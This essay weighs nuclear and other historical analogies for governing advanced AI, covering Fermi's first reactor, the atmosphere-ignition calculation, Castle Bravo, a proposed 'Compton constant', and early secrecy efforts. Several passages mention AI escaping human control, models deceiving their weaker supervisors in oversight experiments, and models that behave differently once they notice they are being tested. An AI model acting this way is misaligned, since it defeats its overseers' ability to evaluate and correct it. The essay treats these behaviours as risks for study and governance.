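# Historical analogies for regulating advanced AI, from nuclear weapons and relativity to encryption

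## The argument from past technologies and how to test it

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often point to dangerous technologies that governments have already restrained. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, but people also cite genetic engineering, encryption and aviation. A historical analogy of this kind is an argument that what held for a past technology will hold for AI because the two share the features that mattered. These arguments mostly concern advanced AI, meaning the most capable general systems and their expected successors. Superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work, is at the far end of that range.

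Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A past technology was as dangerous as advanced AI is likely to be.
2. Governments or scientists made rules for it.
3. Humans stayed in control of it.
4. So rules can keep humans in control of AI.

Historians can check the claims about the past, but someone could accept all of them and still deny that they bear on AI. The conclusion about AI also depends on two claims that people rarely state. The first is that the rules, rather than luck, expense or mutual fear, kept the earlier technology under control. The second is that whatever made those rules work also exists for AI.

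### Who makes the argument, and who objects

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites around the world. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed an equivalent agency for AI.

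In 2026 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson used the same precedent to support a much larger demand. Closing the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, which he hosted, he called for a treaty under which no one builds superintelligence. He argued that each side in the Cold War came to see that a nuclear exchange would kill everybody, and "that's what brought people to the table". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had told the same audience that stopping the race to superintelligence would be easier than nuclear arms control.

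*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for a ban, and gives more detail on how to enforce one. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that building advanced AI, like building a nuclear bomb, takes a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that make them, and satellites can spot the data centres. To readers who think a treaty is unrealistic, Miotti replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945.

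So people use the nuclear analogy to make at least three arguments. Altman uses it to argue for an institution, Tyson to suggest a motive for agreeing, and Miotti to propose a way of catching cheats. These arguments can fail separately. The existence of the IAEA is not evidence that rival governments will come to fear superintelligence, and a government that does fear it may still be unable to find a hidden data centre.

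Some of the objections are commercial. Making Science Public (2024), a blog, quoted the complaint that rules modelled on nuclear ones would not stop people from building powerful AI but "will protect tech companies from competition". An investor in smaller AI companies has an obvious reason to make that complaint. Scholars of nuclear policy have different reasons for doubt. Klyman and Piliero, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities, and that copying the nuclear approach will not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that the harder and more urgent work is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks, and that this was also true of nuclear weapons. None of these scholars opposes regulation as such,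 but they object to using nuclear policy as the model.

### Fissile material and trained weights

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If, on average, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. If more than one does, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it finishes in about a millionth of a second. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and it is very hard to get. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to enrich it to around 90 per cent, today usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must then be separated chemically from the spent fuel (reprocessing). Both routes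 require large specialised plants. Most would-be bomb-makers lack the material, though the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Engineers start with random weights and train the model on enormous amounts of text, rather than setting the weights by hand. At each step the model predicts the next word, and the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program, and developers then train it further on tasks and on examples of good answers. Training and running AI models requires compute, which means specialised chips and processing. Miotti describes the result as something engineers "grow" out of data, with internal workings that are opaque even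 to its developers. Once trained, the weights are a file that people can copy like any other. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

### Telling a good analogy from a bad one

Analogies persuade people whether or not they are sound. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three studies with a total of 4,444 people and found that appeals to history raise the US public's confidence in its leaders' foreign policy decisions. This is a reason to test analogies in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing they feel.

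The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Thomas Reid reasoned this way in 1785 when he argued that other planets might hold living creatures, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new case, and matched them line by line. Each line falls into one of three groups, which the economist John Maynard Keynes had named in 1921. The positive analogy consists of features both cases share, the negative analogy of features only one has, and the neutral analogy of whatever is still unknown about the new case. The conclusion always starts out in the neutral analogy. People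 look to precedents for regulating AI because nobody yet knows whether rules will keep it under human control.

Counting the lines to see which group is longest does not work, as an example from Peter Achinstein, another philosopher, shows. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, some likenesses are irrelevant, and no one has found a general rule for picking out the relevant ones.

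Hesse answered that, in the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be no compelling reason to deny the same connection in the new case, and the new case must not have been shown to lack an essential property or cause found in the familiar one. Hesse also required the two cases to look alike in observable ways, which philosophers have criticised as too narrow, since mathematicians reason well from purely formal likenesses. Reid's argument is weak by the causal test, because little on the list explains why the Earth has life.

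How much an analogy must establish also depends on the conclusion. A modest likeness is enough to show that an idea deserves serious attention, for example that rules for AI could work and governments should therefore study them. To conclude that rules will keep AI under control, one must show that the causes that made rules work for the earlier technology are also present for AI.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, wanted a method that a busy official could carry out on a sheet of paper. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises the procedure from their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Officials first write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone offers an analogy, the officials list the similarities and differences between the two cases. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* adds May's rule of thumb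 that anyone who cannot find at least three of each should consult a historian.

Neustadt and May's success story was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn him against the strike. The advisers dropped less useful parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. The case illustrates the method well but is rather thin evidence that it works, since Neustadt and May picked the case themselves and Kennedy's team was working more than twenty years before the method existed.

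Klyman and Piliero's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons lists ten similarities and ten differences, which easily satisfies May's rule. Both technologies pose catastrophic risks, are dual-use (they have both civilian and military or harmful uses) and can set off arms races. Only AI is general-purpose, decentralised and led by private companies. These lists become useful when someone applies them to a specific claim, but on their own they don't show whether a particular rule would work. The entry that AI "can resemble human intelligence", for instance, has no bearing on whether a government can keep track of chips.

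Suppose someone argues that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, so they can slow the spread of dangerous AI by controlling compute.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker needs a scarce physical input | Yes, fissile material | Yes, advanced chips | Shared |
| Few actors can produce that input | Yes | Yes | Shared |
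| The input gives off radiation that instruments can detect | Yes | No | Unshared |
| Every further copy uses up more of the input | Yes | No, weights copy like any file | Unshared |
| The input will stay scarce as techniques improve | So far, yes | Nobody knows | Unknown |

Hesse's question about causes now matters most. Controlling fissile material limited the number of bombs because each bomb needs its own supply. Compute works the same way for *training* a model of the highest capability, so the lesson transfers there, but not to a model that already exists. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, making another copy takes almost no resources, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Klyman and Piliero similarly conclude that governments can restrict who builds the most capable models but have little hope of stopping a finished one from spreading. According to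 Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for governing compute, concede both unshared features. On the unknown feature, Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed until monitoring becomes impossible, possibly within a few years. If Miotti is right, the lesson will then stop applying to training too.

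An entry in the lists can also get the history wrong. Klyman and Piliero say that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, but that no comparable line separates harmless from harmful AI. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, answers that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. Governments drew it through long political and technical bargaining. If so, the lack of an obvious line in AI today is a weaker objection than it looks, because the founders of the nuclear order had no obvious line either.

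### What researchers take from the nuclear case

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". She read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up works in the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging much with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing treaties to cover AI weapons.

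The 43 fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but no one had built one. Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that no AI project should put off its safety work in the belief that secrecy will preserve its lead. The second area is strategy between rival powers. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the idea of an "IAEA for AI" gets a good deal of both attention and criticism. The fourth and newest is safety regulation inside one country. One proposal would apply a principle from nuclear regulation, that a developer must show in advance that its risks stay below a set threshold.

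Hatz's main finding is that many of these uses do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Nuclear history is a source of *concepts*. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Nuclear history is also a source of *warnings*, and differences between the technologies are useful here because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. It also makes *bold proposals* respectable. Because Niels Bohr could propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, a scholar can now suggest an international monopoly over compute and be taken seriously.

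The way Hatz selected the works probably biases this finding. Few people study a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it if they think the comparison is worthless, and she notes that strong criticism of the IAEA model has also appeared in popular outlets, which her search was not designed to cover. She also defends the analogy as a source of concepts, warnings and bold ideas, which would be useful even if every attempt to control AI were going to fail. That defence doesn't support the claim that humanity can control AI because it controlled the bomb. For that claim to hold, the causes that made control of the bomb possible would have to be present for AI too, and the historical record offers little evidence about those causes. Hatz reports that several authors caution that there was only one nuclear age, and that nobody can rerun it with different rules.

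Looking at more than one technology helps a little. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's catalogue for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. The entries include nuclear weapons, brains, aliens, electricity and pollution. The choice of analogy matters because officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may ignore dangers that arise during development. But an analogy's influence is limited. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read of crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read of it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred policing, though a smaller one.

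*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their rules, and because they differ from one another. The report compares them on four features: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, whether it is dual-use, whether newcomers face high barriers, and whether there are physical assets to control. Only nuclear technology has all four. Encryption poses risks and has military uses, but newcomers face low barriers and there are no physical assets to control.

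Four cases are too few to show which feature made the difference, and some of the classifications are debatable. Vermeer marks genetic engineering as not dual-use, which works only because the report treats biological weapons separately. Still, the comparison allows for different answers depending on what AI turns out to be. If AI is dangerous, expensive and physically traceable, Vermeer looks to nuclear governance. If it poses little risk, the internet is the better guide. If it is dangerous and cheap, genetic engineering may be a more useful model, with the history of encryption as a warning.

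### Five questions for each past technology

The useful questions about any past technology are those that reveal why its rules held or failed, because those reasons determine whether its lessons apply to AI.

1. *What physical or legal thing did the rules control?* It might be a metal, a laboratory's funding or an export licence. Vermeer finds that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical things, and that controls on knowledge and software are often necessary but rarely enough.

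2. *Who held it?* States held most of the risky nuclear technology when the IAEA began work in the 1950s. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, hold the equivalent in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

3. *Could anyone see a breach?* A nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries. A person who copies a file of weights need not leave any sign that an outsider could notice.

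4. *How did people know the danger?* They may have calculated it, measured it or lived through it. Many writers hold that Hiroshima convinced the world to act, which would be bad news for AI if action has to wait for a catastrophe. Röhrlich thinks that story too simple: it took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, and several of the people involved doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading at all.

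5. *Did a human decide each use?* Every nuclear weapon so far has waited for someone to give the order. An AI agent pursues a task through many steps without a human choosing each one, and Miotti, for all his reliance on the nuclear precedent, accepts that a superintelligent system would be an actor and not a tool.

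## How physicists calculated the danger of the first reactor and bombs

When people say that scientists understood nuclear technology before they used it, they mean that physicists in the 1940s could name the ways a reactor or a bomb might run out of control, write an equation for each, and check many of the numbers in a laboratory. The physicists did this for the first reactor and for the fear that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and they were right both times. But in 1954 Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs, misjudged the power of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of two and a half.

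### Chicago Pile-1

In the autumn of 1942 a team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The team stacked layers of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium metal or uranium oxide in every other layer. Graphite slows the fast neutrons released when a nucleus splits, which makes them far more likely to split another uranium-235 nucleus.

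The behaviour of the pile depended on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. How quickly it grows also depends on the generation time, the average time from one fission to the next. Engineers describe the growth by its period, the time in which the power multiplies by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e):

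period ≈ generation time ÷ (k − 1)

Suppose k is 1.001 and the generation time is 0.0001 seconds. The period is then 0.1 seconds, so in one second the power grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. That is too fast for anyone to stop by pushing in a control rod.

Reactors are manageable because a few of the neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, more than 99 per cent of the neutrons come out at once. These are called *prompt* neutrons. The remaining 0.65 per cent or so, the *delayed* neutrons, come from the radioactive fragments of the split nucleus, on average about 13 seconds later. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone cause only about 0.9945 new fissions per fission, so the reaction cannot grow without the delayed ones. The delayed neutrons raise the average generation time from 0.0001 seconds to about 0.085 seconds, and the formula then gives a period of 85 seconds. A more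 careful calculation, which treats the various fragments separately, gives roughly a minute, which is slow enough for a person to control the reaction by moving a control rod by hand.

This protection ends when k reaches about 1.0065. Above that, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and their short generation time again determines how fast it grows. A reactor operator therefore has a margin of less than one per cent between a steady reaction, at k = 1, and this threshold.

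Fermi's team used measurements to track how close the pile was to the lower edge of that band, where k equals 1. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies them by a factor that grows without limit as k approaches 1. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. As Fermi reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. The result had to fall to zero at the layer where k reached 1.

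| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A line through these points reaches zero at about the 56th layer, so the team knew where the threshold was before they reached it, and they built one layer beyond it. Well before then, they had put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and any one strip could stop the reaction.

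On 2 December 1942 the team pulled out the last cadmium strip in stages. Herbert Anderson, who was there, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago Pile-1* that Fermi worked out each step on a slide rule, announced how high the counters would go, and was right every time. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. The team let the power rise to about half a watt before the safety rods dropped in. Fermi found the pile rather easy to hold steady by hand, because moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then was enough to correct for changes in air pressure.

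The team still took precautions in case its calculations were wrong. Two safety rods would fall into the reactor automatically if the neutron count passed a set limit. Walter Zinn tied another emergency rod to the balcony rail, and Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Hilberry later said he felt "silly as hell", according to Argonne National Laboratory.

Some caution was justified, because the earlier estimates had been off. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, records that the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The design was deliberately generous, but Fermi also concluded that experiments on smaller stacks had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error was in the dangerous direction and about half as large as the range of k in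 which delayed neutrons keep a reactor slow. It did no harm because the team added one layer at a time and measured as they went.

Los Alamos later crossed the upper edge of the band on purpose. Otto Frisch (1945), in *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, describes a device that dropped a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a larger block of it. For about a hundredth of a second, prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction, and the number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion. An assembly left in that state would have blown up, so the physicists took their static measurements in safer arrangements and extrapolated. Sideways shifts of the slug within its guides changed k by about 0.1 per cent, which altered the size of the burst enormously, so they tilted the apparatus by 1.5 degrees to make the slug always slide down the same side.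 If the operator performed the steps in the wrong order, an electrical interlock released the slug harmlessly.

Two of Frisch's co-authors, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents while working by hand on a plutonium core. Daghlian dropped a heavy brick onto it in August 1945, and Slotin's screwdriver slipped in May 1946. Both knew the physics about as well as anyone alive, but neither was using the kind of interlocks Frisch describes when his accident happened.

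### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a fission bomb might start nuclear fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction would spread around the world. Teller's early calculations suggested that this could happen, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, looked into the problem with others and concluded that it could not happen.

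The fullest early version of the argument that is now public is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. They imagined a mass of air that was already extremely hot and asked whether the air would gain energy faster than it lost energy.

To estimate the energy gains, the physicists needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide, which nobody had measured. They therefore assumed that practically every collision hard enough to bring two nuclei into contact would produce fusion. They also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, which was at the high end for the reactions they thought likely.

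The losses came from electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of sustaining the reaction. If the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature, the hot air cools and the reaction stops.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It was large at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which seems a small margin when life on Earth was at stake. Their report gave other grounds for confidence. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air some 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because the fast particles from fusion would escape from a smaller ball and take their energy with them. They estimated that this would require a bomb of more than a thousand cubic metres. In a ball of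 hot air that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

The report acknowledged a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically. It recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at Trinity than it would be for later bombs, because the conclusions for Trinity rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the flash at Trinity and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

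Later measurements filled most of the gaps. After Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the fear in 1975, the weapons laboratory at Livermore repeated the calculation. Batzel (1975) reports in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that physicists had by then measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Livermore assumed rates far above the measured ones and a 375-megaton explosion that released its energy in a fraction of a microsecond. The simulated reaction in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. A simulated ocean with more than 100 times the real amount of heavy hydrogen did not burn either. Batzel, who directed the laboratory, called ignition "completely impossible".

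The best-known number, about three in a million, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, not from any of these calculations. Compton, who had run the wartime reactor project in Chicago, told Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. When Dudley repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

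Bethe was right about the physics. LA-602 contains an inequality between energy losses and gains, which doesn't yield odds of three in a million. But in 1945, when the key reaction rate was still a guess, there was some chance that the argument contained a mistake. Buck's account doesn't explain where Compton's figure came from. The figure may have reflected his confidence in his colleagues more than the physics of nitrogen.

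### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT, but it yielded about 15 megatons.

The fuel was lithium combined with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. Only about 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would add very little to the explosion. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 therefore supplied more tritium for fusion, and the additional neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

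The explosion threw up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited islands to the east. On Rongelap, more than 100 kilometres away, children played in it. The Americans evacuated the islanders about two days later, after many had felt sick and had itching or burning skin. Visible burns and hair loss appeared about two weeks after the explosion. The Rongelap people returned in 1957, when US officials told them it was safe, and left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it. Many of those who had been children in 1954 developed thyroid tumours.

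The ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The injuries resulted both from the bomb's unexpected power and from officials' decision to go ahead even though the latest forecasts showed the winds becoming less favourable.

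The Bravo designers left a reaction out of their calculation, so checking their arithmetic, which was correct, would not have revealed the mistake. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could have made the same kind of mistake, but they protected themselves by using the most dangerous value they could defend wherever they were unsure of a number. The Bravo team instead used its best estimate for lithium-7. If the planners had assumed that all the lithium might burn, they would have had to prepare for a much larger explosion.

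The ignition calculations also left something out, though the omission did less damage. *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News, 2024) reports that the nuclear astrophysicists Michael Wiescher and Karlheinz Langanke re-examined the wartime work and found the models fairly good. But the wartime physicists had overlooked that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, which later tests spread through every living thing on Earth.

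### A Compton constant for AI

Several AI researchers think that developers should have to produce something like the ignition calculation before they build superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed this with three of his students. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark argues that companies "have to calculate the percentage" and that feeling good about their systems is not enough. He expects that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He told the newspaper that his own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential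 threat.

Sources disagree about the number that inspired the name. Engels and colleagues, who call the Compton story apocryphal, give his figure as 3 in 100,000, while the Guardian gives one in three million and Buck's article gives three in one million. The largest of these is 90 times the smallest. Few people seem to have noticed the discrepancy, probably because nobody has used the figure in a calculation.

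A properly calculated probability would be useful because developers are likely to take the same risk many times. Engels and colleagues imagine humanity repeatedly using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, with the same chance p of permanently losing control each time. The chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, that chance falls below one half after 69 rounds. If p is three in a million, it takes about 230,000 rounds. Calling both risks "small" would hide the difference that matters most. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the rounds are independent, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true for AI.

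The hard part is estimating p. As a start, Engels and colleagues had weaker language models try to supervise stronger ones in four simple games. For a fixed gap in ability, the estimated success rates ranged from about 9 to 52 per cent, depending on the game. They note that the games are simplified and that the models were deceptive because the researchers had told them to be. These results show that the success rate depends heavily on the kind of supervision, but they can't yet be converted into a probability for a real system.

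Expert opinion doesn't narrow the estimate much either. Engels and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the default outcome, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it negligible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged that the chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade is above zero. That is only a lower limit on the risk, whereas LA-602 was reassuring because it set an upper limit.

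LA-602 could set an upper limit because physicists already had a theory that identified the relevant quantities. They knew what air is made of and which of its nuclei could fuse. The size of a nucleus set a plausible ceiling on the reaction rate, and by conservation of energy, any energy lost as radiation could not also heat the air. No accepted theory of AI provides equivalents. Researchers cannot list all the ways a system might escape control, have no agreed unit for measuring its ability to do so, and cannot yet reliably determine its aims from its weights.

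Mathematical models of AI progress have to fill this gap with assumptions. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), for instance, derives exact laws for the timing of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research speeds itself up without limit. To model safety, it divides the capability of human oversight by the capability of the AI and treats the ratio as a measure of whether oversight is adequate. The paper calls this "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". One useful result is that, in the model, oversight can fall behind even when AI progress is slow enough to avoid an explosion. But the model requires the rate at which oversight research gets harder as an input, and the paper recommends measuring it.

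A bare percentage from an AI company would not be very useful at present. A company with a product to release has an incentive to choose assumptions that make the number small, and outsiders would have no theory to correct it with. It would be more useful to require companies to give the argument behind the number and to assume the most dangerous plausible value wherever they are unsure. Livermore could recheck LA-602 thirty years later because the report stated its assumptions.

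### Yudkowsky and Soares on narrow margins

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nuclear reactors are hard to control because the reaction is much faster than its operators, feeds on itself, and has only a narrow margin between dying out and exploding. Complications inside the reactor can push it across that margin. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction that the rods were supposed to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AI to have all of these difficulties, and its makers have nothing like the theory that nuclear engineers had.

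Optimists tend to overlook that the first reactor was easy to run partly by luck. Delayed neutrons made it so, and they are a natural property of uranium that nobody designed. Plutonium-239 gives only about a third as many. AI development may also have natural limits on its speed, such as the time it takes to build chips or run experiments, but nothing guarantees that it does.

The comparison is weaker where it implies a sharp threshold. Physicists know that a reactor's chain reaction starts growing much faster at a k of about 1.0065, because they can derive the figure and have tested it. Nobody knows whether AI has such a point. People might instead lose control gradually, with many failures along the way that they could notice and correct, or different abilities might have different thresholds. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this uncertainty makes matters worse, since an engineer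 can't choose a safe distance from a threshold without knowing where it is.

Fermi found the point at which a pile would become critical by measuring it while it was still safe. This worked because a pile just below that point (k = 1) obeys the same equations as one just above it. AI developers similarly test weaker models before they build stronger ones, but they have no measurement that is known to fall to zero at the point of danger. A capable model may also work out that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem Fermi did not have with uranium.

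## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1939 to 1946

Some of the physicists who made the atomic bomb possible also tried to prevent an arms race. Before the United States entered the war, they tried to keep the key discoveries secret. Later they proposed that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, and in 1946 the US government took a version of that plan to the United Nations (UN). Neither effort prevented the race, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

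### Szilard's secrecy campaign and the Soviet spies

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He patented the idea and in 1936 gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

News of fission became public in January 1939. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Szilard expected Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to see that fission might allow a chain reaction, and he wanted to ask both to keep quiet. A bad cold delayed him, and Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all recognized the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard eventually persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's group published two papers in *Nature*, in March and April 1939. The second showed that fission releases enough neutrons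 for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed.

Ord thinks scientists such as Joliot-Curie resisted secrecy mainly because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected on principle because he believed science had to stay open and above national disputes. Such secrecy also works only if every group that could make the discovery agrees to it, and any group that delays publishing may lose the credit to one that doesn't.

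Szilard later had more success, persuading Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite inaccurately and relied instead on heavy water, which was hard to get and easy to sabotage. Ord thinks they probably relied on heavy water because Fermi had not published, but Soviet physicists did publish accurate graphite figures, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. In 1940 Szilard also got Louis Turner to hold back a letter describing how to make what we now call plutonium.

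People sometimes cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that checked this story. Hatz reports that Grace found Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what others might do with their research.

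Wartime secrecy was much stricter, but Soviet spies still got through it. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret research on the bomb. American scientists saw the same research at about the same time. In 1943 a spy, possibly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, told the Soviets that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 Fuchs passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites estimates that the spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages and saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Few spied for money, and Soviet recruiters had more success with appeals to the good of the world.

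Soviet scientists guessed from the secrecy itself that the Americans were building a bomb, because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb would work at all.

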